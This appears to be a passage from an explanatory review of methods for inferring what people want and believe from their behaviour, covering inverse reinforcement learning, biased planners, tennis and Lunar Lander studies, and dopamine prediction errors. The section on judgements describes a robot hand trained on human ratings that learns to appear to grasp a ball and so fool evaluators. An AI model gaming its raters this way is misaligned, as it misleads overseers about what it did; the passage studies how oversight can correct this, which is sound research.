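The minimised sum is small when the recorded actions are probable. The world model affects this sum only through the constraint, which requires the values to be those a good planner would compute from the known reward and $\hat p_\phi$. Without the constraint, the observer could explain any action by giving it a high value.

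The constraint is hard to satisfy exactly in practice, so the researchers add a penalty of $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\sum\delta_i(s,a)^2$ to the sum, where $\rho$ sets how heavily violations count. They then adjust the values and the world model together in small steps, which avoids solving the Bellman equation again for every candidate world model. Rawat and Rust describe similar shortcuts in economics, where some researchers impose the Bellman equation as a constraint and others penalise violations of it.

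When states are continuous, such as positions and speeds, there are too many to check one by one, so Reddy and colleagues check the Bellman error only at a random sample of states. They also assume that the person expects one definite next state after each action, so the sum over $s'$ has a single term.

### Why the observer needs known rewards and several tasks

A corridor has five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and a player has two buttons that move them one square left or right. The player starts on square 3 and presses the right button until they hit the wall. An observer who knows that the player wants to reach square 1 can infer that the player probably believes the buttons are swapped. Without knowing the goal, the observer would naturally conclude that the player wanted square 5. The algorithm can in principle run without known rewards, but the researchers found that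 this usually makes the correct world model too difficult to learn.

Even when the goal is known, one task is not enough to identify the player's beliefs. The player's behaviour also fits a belief that the right button jumps straight to square 1, or that every button does. If a person believes that every action leads to the best possible state, anything they do looks sensible. Reddy and colleagues call such solutions degenerate.

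More tasks help because the same belief has to explain what the player does in all of them. If the player next has to reach square 5 and presses left, they may believe that the buttons are swapped, or that left jumps to 5 and right jumps to 1. Suppose the goal is then square 2, again starting from square 3. A player who thinks the buttons are swapped will press right. A player who believes in the jumps has no reason to prefer either button, since neither would ever reach square 2.

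The researchers' other remedy is the action-intent prior, which assumes that the person is wrong only about which action has which effect:

$$\hat p(s'|s,a) = \sum_{a'} p(s'|s,a')\, f(a'|s,a)$$

Here $f(a'|s,a)$ is the probability that someone who takes action $a$ expects the effect that $a'$ really has. In the corridor, this rules out the belief that a button causes a jump, because no button does. But it also rules out the driver's belief about braking on ice, because no pedal in her car would have stopped it as quickly as she expected.

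On a 7-by-7 grid with four actions, an unrestricted world model has 9,408 free probabilities, and the prior cuts this to 588. The policy for one task has only 147. A separate policy for each of the 49 possible goal squares brings the total to 7,203, which is still fewer than in the unrestricted world model.

Reddy and colleagues ran simulations on a grid of this size, with 1,000 demonstrations per task. One simulated user had the four directions scrambled in the same way everywhere. Another had them scrambled in ways that varied across the grid, so that "left" might move them down in the top half and right in the bottom half. The inferred world models became more accurate with more tasks, and the consistent confusion was much easier to learn. The action-intent prior could help with the consistent confusion but had mixed effects on the varying one.

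In a second simulation, a user steered a point towards a target while believing that inertia did not exist. Each key press changed the point's speed, but the user expected it to change the position directly, so the point overshot the target and swung back and forth around it. From 49 tasks, the algorithm correctly inferred that the user expected the point to stop as soon as they let go of the key.

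A further test used inferred beliefs to learn what a simulated user wanted. Standard maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), given the true dynamics, failed to learn the reward of a user whose beliefs about directions were scrambled. It succeeded when the researchers gave it the world model that their algorithm had inferred. But all of these simulated users planned well on false beliefs, as the algorithm assumes, so the tests can't show that people plan this way.

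### Lunar Lander

Reddy and colleagues asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The game had nine possible landing sites, which gave the researchers nine tasks with known rewards. Each player practised briefly, then played 45 rounds with computer assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between players.

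The researchers drew 100 random settings of the game's seven physics parameters, such as engine power and game speed, and estimated which settings best explained the unassisted play. Game speed mattered far more than the other six. Players acted as though the game ran more slowly than it did. A slower game also has weaker forces, and players often crashed into the ground as if they had underestimated gravity.

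The assistance used this inferred world model. Whenever a player chose an action $a_h$, the system worked out where the player expected it to take the spacecraft. It then carried out the action that would come closest to this in the real game:

$$a = \arg\min_{a'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p(\cdot|s,a_h)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot|s,a')\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The system never needed information about the player's intended landing site.

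With assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The spacecraft flew 30% more slowly on average, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, but this change was not statistically significant. One would expect these ratings if the system was overriding the players' button presses to do what they intended.

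The study is good evidence that the inferred world model is useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed it. Someone who understood the game perfectly but reacted a third of a second late would also play as though the game were slower than it is. The researchers suggest that people might know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the real dynamics are too hard to use. The results are also consistent with a limitation that people share, because the system assisted each player with a world model learned from earlier players, and models fitted later to each player alone came out the same.

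### What tennis servers believe

Professional tennis is a harder test because the players are experts and the stakes are high. The server aims each serve at the receiver's left, right or body. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) assumed that the server only wants to win the game and used where he serves to infer his beliefs about each direction. These beliefs are the probability that the serve lands in and the probability that he wins the rally if it does.

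These probabilities can depend on the score and on the directions of the two previous first serves, which may affect what researchers call muscle memory. This gives 298 states and 1,788 separate beliefs, far too many to estimate from the 100 to 200 service games available for a typical pair of players. So the researchers assumed that the beliefs follow a functional form with 32 parameters. According to Rawat and Rust, the beliefs are identifiable because the reward is known and the functional form is restricted.

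A server who aims left on 60% of serves and right on 40% must think that left is slightly better. If the server chooses by softmax with a noise scale of 0.005, which is close to several of the estimates, the believed difference in the chance of winning the point is $0.005 \times \log 1.5$, or 0.2 percentage points. Because the noise is so small, a server who mixes directions at all must think they are almost equally good. The researchers use the records of faults and points won to estimate separately how good each direction really is.

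For most of the ten leading pairs of players, the serve directions were not equally good. According to the estimates, Rafael Nadal could raise his share of service games won against Novak Djokovic from 71% to about 92% by serving in better directions. Such a large gain is possible because small advantages add up over a game. If a server's chance of winning each point rises from 50% to 55%, his chance of winning the game rises from 50% to 62.3%.

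Anderson and colleagues attribute most of the loss to false beliefs. They fitted three models, in which the server tries to win the current serve, the current point or the whole game. The point model fitted best for four pairs, the serve model for three and the game model for one. For the other two pairs, a flexible description of behaviour with no planner fitted better than all three. But given correct beliefs, a server who plans only for the point does almost as well as one who plans for the whole game, so the short horizon causes little of the loss.

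The inferred beliefs depend heavily on which planner the researchers assume. The third and fourth columns below give the share of games each server would expect to win if he held the beliefs inferred from his serves.

| Server and receiver | Games actually won | Expected, if he plans for the point | Expected, if he plans for the game | Possible with the best directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 81% | 64% | 88% |
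| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 72% | 58% | 87% |
| Agassi to Sampras | 87% | 85% | 72% | 94% |

Assuming that servers plan for the point implies that they know roughly how often they win but are wrong about which directions work best. Assuming that they plan for the whole game implies that they are also strangely pessimistic. The researchers prefer the first account because it fits most pairs better and predicts the right number of wins. Without the record of wins, they would have had less reason to choose it.

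The errors may be smaller than estimated. Anderson and colleagues note that earlier studies, including one of nearly 500,000 serves, found that serves in each direction win about equally often. When they left previous serves out of their model, the test rejected equal chances of winning a point for only two of the ten pairs. Yet for most pairs they found no clear sign that previous serves affect outcomes.

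The estimated gains are also probably too high. With so few games, the direction that looks best has often just been lucky. The gains remained when the researchers tested their strategies on randomly altered versions of the estimates, but these versions were centred on the same estimates, so they would contain much of the same luck. A receiver would also adapt to a server who always chose the best direction, and nobody has tried these strategies in a real match.

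### Inferring wants and beliefs together

The Lunar Lander and tennis studies both fixed the reward to infer beliefs, but an observer often knows neither the reward nor the beliefs. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2009 that people understand one another by inverse planning, asking what goal would make an action sensible. In 2011 they extended the idea to beliefs, using the example of a student looking for lunch. He walks past a Korean food truck, looks round a corner, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. He probably wanted a third kind of food and thought it might be round the corner. The inference works because the observer knows the campus, can see what the student sees and assumes he can be wrong only about which trucks are there.

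Other researchers restrict beliefs in different ways. Michael Herman and colleagues (2016) estimated the reward and the dynamics together to make better use of scarce data. Their model includes the person's beliefs about the dynamics, but they set those equal to the real dynamics. Reddy and colleagues adapted the method to let the beliefs differ and tried it on the user with scrambled directions. It did better than chance but much worse than inferring the world model first, from tasks with known rewards. Anna Rafferty and colleagues looked for students' misconceptions in educational games by choosing from a list of candidates, so they could find only mistakes someone had already thought of.

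A Bayesian observer starts with a prior probability for each combination of reward and beliefs and updates it on the person's behaviour. Suppose a neighbour of the commuter faces the same choice of roads, with the same noise scale of 5 minutes, but uses the highway on only 27% of mornings. If $p$ is the chance he gives to a jam and $b$ is how much he likes the highway, measured in minutes, his choices imply that $b = 30p - 15$. He may expect a jam one morning in two and be indifferent to the highway itself, or expect a jam one morning in six and dislike the highway by 10 minutes.

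Suppose the observer's prior for $b$ is a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and the prior for $p$ is centred on the true value of 1/6. If the observer trusts people's beliefs to be accurate and gives $p$ a standard deviation of 0.1, the most probable answer is that the neighbour expects jams on 25% of mornings and dislikes the highway by 7 minutes. If the observer is less trusting and gives $p$ a standard deviation of 0.3, the most probable answer is 42% and 2 minutes. As with the first commuter, observing more mornings would not show which answer is right, so the choice between them depends only on the prior.

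Asking people what they want is sometimes easier than inferring it. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) studies people who leave wishes unsaid because they think that events will fulfil them anyway. For example, a tourist who doesn't know that a city has a metro asks for a route to an art museum. She wants to see the river and the centre, but doesn't say so because she expects to walk through them on the way. If a machine sends her by metro, she reaches the museum but misses both.

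The method starts from a set of world models that the person might have. In each one, the machine looks for bottlenecks, the states that every route to the goal must pass through. It tests a state by attaching a large penalty to it and planning a route to the goal. If the best plan still has a positive value, some route avoids the state, so it is not a bottleneck. When the machine can't find a plan that includes all the bottlenecks, it asks the person which ones matter, in an order that minimises the expected cost of the questions. The method therefore assumes that the set includes the person's real world model and that she recognises an unstated wish when asked about it. It will also miss any wish that isn't a bottleneck for her.

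### Beliefs behind a judgement

The same problem arises when the person judges behaviour instead of acting. Developers train many AI systems on people's ratings of what the systems do. In one early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. A system that treats such ratings as accurate learns to put its hand in front of the ball.

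Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting each rating to what the evaluator believed had happened. Let $f(\zeta)$ list the features that are really present in a course of events $\zeta$, and let $g(o)$ list the features that the evaluator believes are present after seeing $o$. If $\theta$ gives the value of each feature, then

$$\text{true worth of } \zeta = \theta\cdot f(\zeta), \qquad \text{rating of } o = \theta\cdot g(o)$$

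The observer knows $f$, $g$ and the ratings, and solves for $\theta$. Suppose the features in the robot example are "hand at the ball" and "ball grasped". An evaluator who sees the hand at the ball from the front always believes that both are present, so $g = (1,1)$. The observer can infer only that $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 10$ from a rating of 10. The evaluator might value the grasp or just the position of the hand.

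Suppose the evaluator also rates a video from the side, in which they can see that the hand is at the ball without holding it. Here $g = (1,0)$, so the observer can infer from a rating of 0 that $\theta_1 = 0$ and therefore $\theta_2 = 10$. The observer can then correct the misleading video's score from 10 to 0.

Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. The ratings determine the true worth of everything that can happen if each true list of features, $f(\zeta)$, is a weighted sum of the believed lists, $g(o)$. Otherwise, $\theta$ can differ in ways that change the true worth without changing any rating. The evaluator's beliefs can be wrong, as long as the observer knows what they are and they vary enough from one observation to the next.

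The requirement to know $g$ is hard to meet, because an observer rarely has even a list of the features that a person thinks in. Lang and Forré show that a richer belief model can sometimes stand in for the exact one. The richer model must be able to reproduce every combination of ratings and true worth that the exact model allows, and it must satisfy the same kind of condition. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but do not test this in experiments.

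### How much can mistaken beliefs explain?

An observer who may attribute any beliefs to a person can explain nearly anything the person does. Lang and Forré point out that one can always model an evaluator as using a single feature, "goodness", and treat each rating as the amount of goodness the evaluator believes is present. This model fits every possible set of ratings, but to use it the observer would already have to know how good everything is. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have shown that the difficulty arises generally when the observer must infer both a person's reward and their departures from rationality.

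Even with the reward fixed, the model can fit a wide range of behaviour. Suppose an observer knows that a commuter cares only about time and has a noise scale of 5 minutes. The observer can explain any rate of highway use between 2% and 88% of mornings by adjusting how likely the commuter believes a jam to be. Only a rate outside that range, such as 95%, would refute the model.

The view can be tested when one set of beliefs has to explain behaviour across many tasks, as in Lunar Lander, or when there are records to compare the beliefs with, as in tennis. A more direct test is to correct the belief and see what the person does. This would distinguish the two commuters who both take the highway on 73% of mornings. The first likes the highway but overestimates the jams, while the second has correct beliefs and no such liking. If both learn that the highway jams on one morning in six, the first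 will raise his highway use to 95% and the second will change nothing. Researchers could test tennis servers the same way, since the tennis study traces their losses to false beliefs about their own serves. A server who saw and believed the success rate of each direction should change where he aims.

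## The view that people plan with limited foresight and known biases

People can know the facts and still act against their own plans, in which case correcting their beliefs does not help. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) give the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. An observer who assumes this person plans well can predict the behaviour by giving smoking a high reward, but will then be wrong about what the person values.

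On this view, people have a stable reward function but deviate systematically from optimal planning. They may overweight the present, for example, or look only a few steps ahead. If a bias is regular enough to describe, an observer can include it in a model of how the person plans, then use that model to infer the reward function from the person's behaviour.

Softmax noise can't explain such regular errors, just as it couldn't explain the driver who always brakes too late on ice. Under softmax, the best action is always the most likely one, so a person with two options should pick the worse one less than half the time, but the smoker picks it nearly every time. Softmax also treats each decision as an independent draw, so a mistake on Monday doesn't help predict the choice on Tuesday.

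### Hyperbolic discounting

The Bellman equation multiplies a reward that is $d$ steps away by $\beta^d$, which economists call exponential discounting. Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It multiplies the reward by $1/(1+kd)$, where $k$ sets how strongly the person favours the present. This weight drops quickly at first and then levels off.

Suppose $k = 1$ and delays are in days. Receiving 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 55 dollars now, so the person would rather have 100 dollars today. If both payments are 30 days further off, the 100 dollars is worth 3.23 dollars now and the 110 dollars is worth 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day they change their mind and prefer the 100 dollars. An exponential discounter never does this, because each day's delay reduces the value of a reward by the same fraction. Skalse and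 Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that no other kind of discounting has this property.

Their example is a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits of exercise, which come one step later, are worth 30. Going home is worth 0. With $k = 1$, the whole plan looks worthwhile to someone at the front desk, since $-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = 1$. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth $-16 + \tfrac{30}{2} = -1$, so she would rather go home. A naive planner doesn't foresee this change of mind and buys a membership she never uses, while a sophisticated planner foresees it and doesn't buy one. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) cites extensive evidence that people reason in both ways, depending on the context.

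Evans and colleagues put both kinds of person into one planner. Let $Q_d(s,a)$ be the value that the person now gives to an action $d$ steps in the future:

$$Q_d(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{1+kd} + \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{next}}(a'|s')\, Q_{d+1}(s',a')$$

Here $\pi_{\text{next}}$ is the person's forecast of their own next choice. A naive planner forecasts a softmax choice over $Q_{d+1}$, as if they would still see the delays as they do today. A sophisticated planner forecasts a softmax choice over $Q_0$, which is correct because both kinds of planner actually choose with $d = 0$.

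### The donut shop on the way to the café

Alice and Beth live in a small simulated town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. Both get more total reward from the café, but donuts are tempting at close range. Alice is a naive planner and takes the shortest route to the café, which passes one of the donut shops, and she goes in when she gets near it. Beth is a sophisticated planner and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

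A good planner would have little reason to take Alice's walk, whatever their preferences, because someone who wanted a donut could have gone to the nearer branch. The observer in this study starts with a prior over rewards, beliefs, discount rates, noise and types of planner, and updates it on the walk. Either Alice's choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a donut, or she would not have set out for it, but not much more, or she would have walked past the shop.

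In another example, someone eats at the donut shop twice and at the café once, taking Beth's long route to get there. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that this person prefers donuts and attributes the café visit to noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, because the detour is best explained as an attempt to avoid temptation.

The researchers had no real diners to study, so they compared their model's explanations with those of human judges. They told 120 people that the walker knew the area and had earlier shown a preference for the café. These judges rated temptation the best explanation of Alice's walk and avoiding temptation the best explanation of Beth's. Two other groups, of 31 and 40 people, wrote their own explanations without being told what the walker knew. Their three most common kinds of explanation matched the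 model's top three, although false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation.

For the three walks, 54% of 50 judges thought the person preferred the café. This is close to the model's 59%, but the margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split. They clearly did not assume that people prefer whatever they choose most often. But agreement with human judges only shows that the model's interpretations of behaviour roughly match people's, and people may misread one another. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

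### Looking only a few steps ahead

Hyperbolic discounting reduces the weight of distant rewards, but someone with a planning horizon of five steps gives the sixth step no weight, which no discount factor above zero can reproduce. In the Google Maps study, a fixed horizon of ten road segments gave a slight gain, but people probably don't always look equally far ahead. In experiments, time pressure makes them plan less deeply, and the prospect of a large loss can stop them from exploring a line of moves further.

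*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, from November 2026, introduces a method called SC-AIRL that lets the horizon vary with the situation. It builds on adversarial IRL, which trains a reward and a policy against each other:

1. A classifier learns to distinguish the person's moves from the model's. Its score for each move serves as the reward, so moves typical of the person earn more.
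2. Four policies learn by trial and error to collect this reward. They share one reward function, but each adds up rewards over a different number of steps, $h$, and uses a learned estimate for everything later.
3. These two steps repeat, with the four policies mixed in equal shares.
4. The researchers then freeze the reward and the policies and train a router, a small neural network that decides how much weight each policy gets in each state.

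The final policy is a weighted average, where $p(h|s)$ is the router's weight for horizon $h$:

$$\pi(a|s) = \sum_h p(h|s)\,\pi^h(a|s)$$

The researchers set an additional reward or penalty for how an attempt ends, such as a penalty for a collision, so the method infers only part of the reward it plans with.

The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 52 people who crossed a simulated road on foot and 47 people who drove on a simulated highway. The pedestrian policies looked 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps ahead, and the driver policies looked 2.4 to 4.8 seconds ahead. The table gives the share of moves that each model predicted correctly in traffic situations not used for training.

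| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed horizon | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| A mix of horizons, fixed for each attempt | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| A mix of horizons that varies with the state (SC-AIRL) | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning, which learns no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

SC-AIRL improves on standard adversarial IRL by about 10 percentage points for pedestrians and 9 for drivers. Most of the pedestrian gain appears with a single five-step horizon, though that model also uses a simpler form of reward. For drivers, about half the gain depends on letting the mix vary with the state. Behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning, still predicts best in both tasks, and on the highway a simple rule based on the time to collision does just as well.

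The researchers also compared the inferred horizons with questionnaire scores. Pedestrians with higher anxiety scores varied their horizon less (correlation −0.30, p = 0.033), but this link was no longer significant after adjusting for task score. Near a vehicle, pedestrians tended to look fewer steps ahead and drivers more. These shifts were larger in people who scored higher on motor impulsivity, the tendency to act without thinking. After adjusting for task score, the link with impulsivity was fairly strong for drivers (0.42, p = 0.003) but not significant for pedestrians (p = 0.080).

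The evidence for these links is weak. When the researchers retrained the model, the drivers' estimated shifts in horizon were only weakly reproducible. The method also produced a correlation with anxiety of about the same size in a simulation where horizons never depended on the situation. The researchers warn against using the measure for diagnosis, and note that both tasks were simulated road tasks.

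It is also unclear how well the inferred horizon measures foresight. Each policy uses an estimate of the rewards beyond its horizon, and the policies differ because these estimates are imperfect. If the estimates were exact, the training signal would be the same on average for every horizon. The researchers call the horizon a proxy for foresight and suggest testing it by putting people under time pressure, which should shorten the inferred horizon.

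### Does the list of biases ever end?

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues use an example to show that inferring what a person wants depends on assuming the right bias. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take will conclude that the student wanted to finish on time. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting instead may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine that acted on the second conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

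The researchers doubt that anyone can list every bias in advance. People may also have several biases at once, and the biases they show in a laboratory task may differ from those they show elsewhere.

One reply is that an incomplete list of biases can still be useful. A few planning horizons and a router already improve predictions of how people cross a road, and a single discount parameter can change which restaurant a person seems to prefer. Leaving biases out is no safer, since softmax choice also assumes that people err in a particular way. A known bias can even help an observer infer what someone wants. In *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, an optimist risks falling into a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, which reveals a preference that a rational person's caution would hide.

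This reply works well when the aim is prediction, because researchers can test each added bias on new behaviour and drop it if it doesn't help. It is weaker when the aim is to learn what someone wants, because leaving out a bias can distort the inferred reward, and the error may not show up in the model's predictions.

### Learning the planner from data

If nobody can list the biases, an observer might still learn the whole planner from behaviour, but only with further assumptions. Without them, a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy fits the behaviour perfectly, whatever the reward is. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They must also assume either that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. Otherwise, the observer could mistake a perfect planner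 for someone who has the opposite reward function and always makes the worst possible choice.

They tested this with simulated walkers in small mazes. Some walkers planned optimally, while others were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, were short-sighted, or had too much or too little confidence in where their moves would take them. Each of these six types also had a version with softmax noise.

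With known rewards, the method trains a neural network on 7,000 examples to turn rewards into policies. It then freezes the network and, for each new maze, adjusts the reward until the network's policy matches the walker's. Without known rewards, the method first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

The researchers scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring what share of the maximum true reward the plan collected. Averaged over all twelve walkers, the method with known rewards scored 89.5% and the method with a near-optimal start scored about 86%. The same kind of network scored 79.7% under the assumption of softmax choice and 67.0% under the assumption of optimal choice.

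But the network was a poor planner. For the optimal walker, an exact planner scored 98.1%, against about 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their full results favour learning more than this conclusion suggests. The exact planner scored between 87% and 99% for walkers without noise but only about 9% for two of the noisy ones, and it averaged 71.9% over all twelve.

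In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, using examples where the reward is known. They do this without learning a planner, which avoids the problem of learning a poor one. They prove that the method gives the best possible estimate on average if there is enough data, the network is flexible enough, and new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. On Shah and colleagues' mazes, the method scored close to 100% for every kind of walker.

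The method also worked when the demonstrations were not attempts at the task. A simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a target, but in the demonstrations the arm only reached towards the target without picking anything up. On a scale where 0 is the starting distance and 1 is the target, a robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82. One trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and imitation methods scored 0 or less. The main failures came from having too few training examples of states with known rewards, which sometimes gave the inferred reward false peaks that attracted the robot.

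Known rewards are easy to obtain in a simulator. With people, researchers can assign goals, as in Lunar Lander, but they must then assume that people pursue assigned goals the same way they pursue their own. That assumption may be reasonable for steering a robot arm, but it is much less reasonable for choosing a career, where nobody has a set of examples labelled with what each person really wanted. Schwarzer and colleagues used only simulated behaviour, as did Shah and colleagues, so neither study shows how well these methods would work on human biases.

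### Predicting consistent mistakes

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, did test their method on real people, but they assumed that the observer knows the reward. Their method doesn't need a list of biases or examples of human behaviour from which to learn a planner. It assumes that people are usually close to optimal and that they make the same mistakes repeatedly. The person therefore chooses a whole policy by softmax, instead of choosing each action separately:

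$$P(\pi) \propto e^{J(\pi)/\sigma}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the person's expected total discounted reward under policy $\pi$. After seeing some of the person's actions, the observer uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each policy.

Suppose a commuter has a habit of taking either the highway or the side street, and follows it on 95% of mornings. The highway is faster, so an observer starts with a 73% probability that the habit is to take the highway. The observer then expects the commuter to take the side street tomorrow with a probability of about 29%. If he takes it once, the probability that he takes it again rises to 84%, and after four mornings in a row it is about 95%. If the observer instead assumed ordinary softmax choice and a known reward, the prediction would never change.

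Laidlaw and Dragan used recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens they tried, ordinary softmax choice predicted players' next actions no better than random guessing. Their new method did almost as well as behaviour cloning trained on other people's games, although it had less than three minutes of play to adapt to each person. It also helped train a machine to cooperate with a simulated player.

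This is strong evidence that softmax noise is a bad model of people's mistakes, at least in this game. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a planner that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't be used to recover an unknown reward. They expect their better planner to improve inferences about rewards, but leave that for future work.

### Why better prediction does not show that the reward is right

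Shah and colleagues' results contain a counterexample. The researchers also measured how well each method predicted the walkers' moves after the maze walls had changed but the rewards had not. The table gives the results for the optimal walker.

| Method | True reward collected using the inferred reward | Moves predicted in changed mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
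| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that best predicted the walker's moves learned almost nothing useful about the reward, while the method that predicted them worst recovered the reward almost perfectly. Exact moves are hard to predict in these mazes, even for an observer who knows what the walker wants, because several moves are often equally good. Learning from scratch could produce good predictions from a wrong planner and a wrong reward, because their errors could cancel out.

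SC-AIRL's better predictions are not evidence that it inferred a better reward. Its rewards correlated with those of standard adversarial IRL at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, so the two methods inferred similar rewards even though their accuracy differed by 9 or 10 percentage points. Both could still be wrong about the reward. The researchers don't treat the inferred reward as the person's true reward or use it to predict behaviour in other environments.

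Even a perfect model of the bias may not be enough. Suppose an observer knows that the woman at the gym is a naive hyperbolic discounter with $k = 1$ and knows exactly how noisy her choices are. Two different reward functions fit her behaviour equally well:

| What she wants | Buying a membership | Exercising | Benefits afterwards | Going home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To get fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
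| To have a membership | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, buying a membership is worth 1 to her at the front desk, and exercising is worth −1 once she has it. She therefore makes each choice with the same probability in both cases, however long the observer watches. But if she gave future rewards their full weight, exercising would be worth 14 in the first case and −1 in the second.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects hyperbolic discounters in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, whatever their true reward. The only exception is when the unbiased planner would weight the next step exactly as the person does. A limited horizon can also cause the problem. Someone who wanted to help the woman at the gym would therefore have to ask her what she wants, because a reminder to exercise would be useful in the first case and merely annoying in the second.

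## The view that people are learning systems driven by reward in the brain

Rust claimed only that Harold Zurcher acted as if he had solved the Bellman equation. Many neuroscientists make a stronger claim, that the brain actually runs something like a reinforcement-learning algorithm. On this view, some parts of the brain produce a reward signal, other parts learn to predict it, and a person's tastes and plans are the results of this learning so far. Researchers can test this claim with electrodes and brain scanners as well as with records of choices.

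If people are learning from reward, their choices keep changing while the observer watches, and the early ones may be a poor guide to what they will turn out to like. The views described so far treat the person's reward function, beliefs and biases as fixed during that time.

### Reward prediction errors

The commuter who gave up on the highway after a few bad mornings was learning from the gap between what he got and what he expected. Neuroscientists call this gap the reward prediction error. If $V(s)$ is the value a learner has stored for state $s$, the error $\delta$ and the update are

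$$\delta = r + \beta V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

This is the Q-learning rule applied to states instead of actions. It is a form of temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology in the early 1980s.

Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets a drop of juice with a reward of 1. The step size $\alpha$ is 0.2, and there is no discounting. On the first trial the light has no stored value, so the juice produces an error of $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$, and the light's value rises to 0.2. On the second trial the error is 0.8 and the value rises to 0.36. After ten trials the light's value is 0.89, so the monkey almost fully expects the juice, and the next error is only about 0.11.

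By then the surprise comes at the light. The monkey can't predict when the light will come on, so the value just beforehand is about zero, and the error when it comes on is 0.89. If the juice doesn't follow, the error is $0 + 0 - 0.89$, or −0.89.

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed that dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys behave much like $\delta$. Before training, the neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and did not respond to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its normal rate when the juice was due.

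The same rule explains a result from animal learning called blocking. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food will learn nothing about a sound that researchers later play along with the light. The light already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error to learn from.

Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways, and their bursts did not differ between a morsel of apple and a drop of juice. This is what we would expect if the brain measured different rewards on a single scale, as the reinforcement-learning view assumes, although apple and juice are easier to compare than money and pride. But an observer can't gauge what an animal wants from its dopamine, because a trained monkey shows no burst when its juice arrives on time, though it presumably likes the juice as much as ever.

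### Disputes about dopamine

In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) call the prediction-error account one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience but acknowledge that it is controversial. Its main current rival is ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), a model in which an animal that receives a reward looks back for the events that might have caused it. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026), dopamine in this model signals that an event is a likely cause, not that a prediction was wrong.

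The two accounts make different predictions about timing. In the monkey example, the prediction-error account implies that the burst at the light and the dip at the missing juice are the same size on every trial, so they should develop together. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), researchers sometimes withheld an expected reward and found that responses to the cue appeared after about 25 of these trials, while dips at the missing reward took about 107. ANCCR predicts this delay. The researchers accept that a modified prediction-error model, in which animals first learn that a reward will come and only later learn when, might predict it too.

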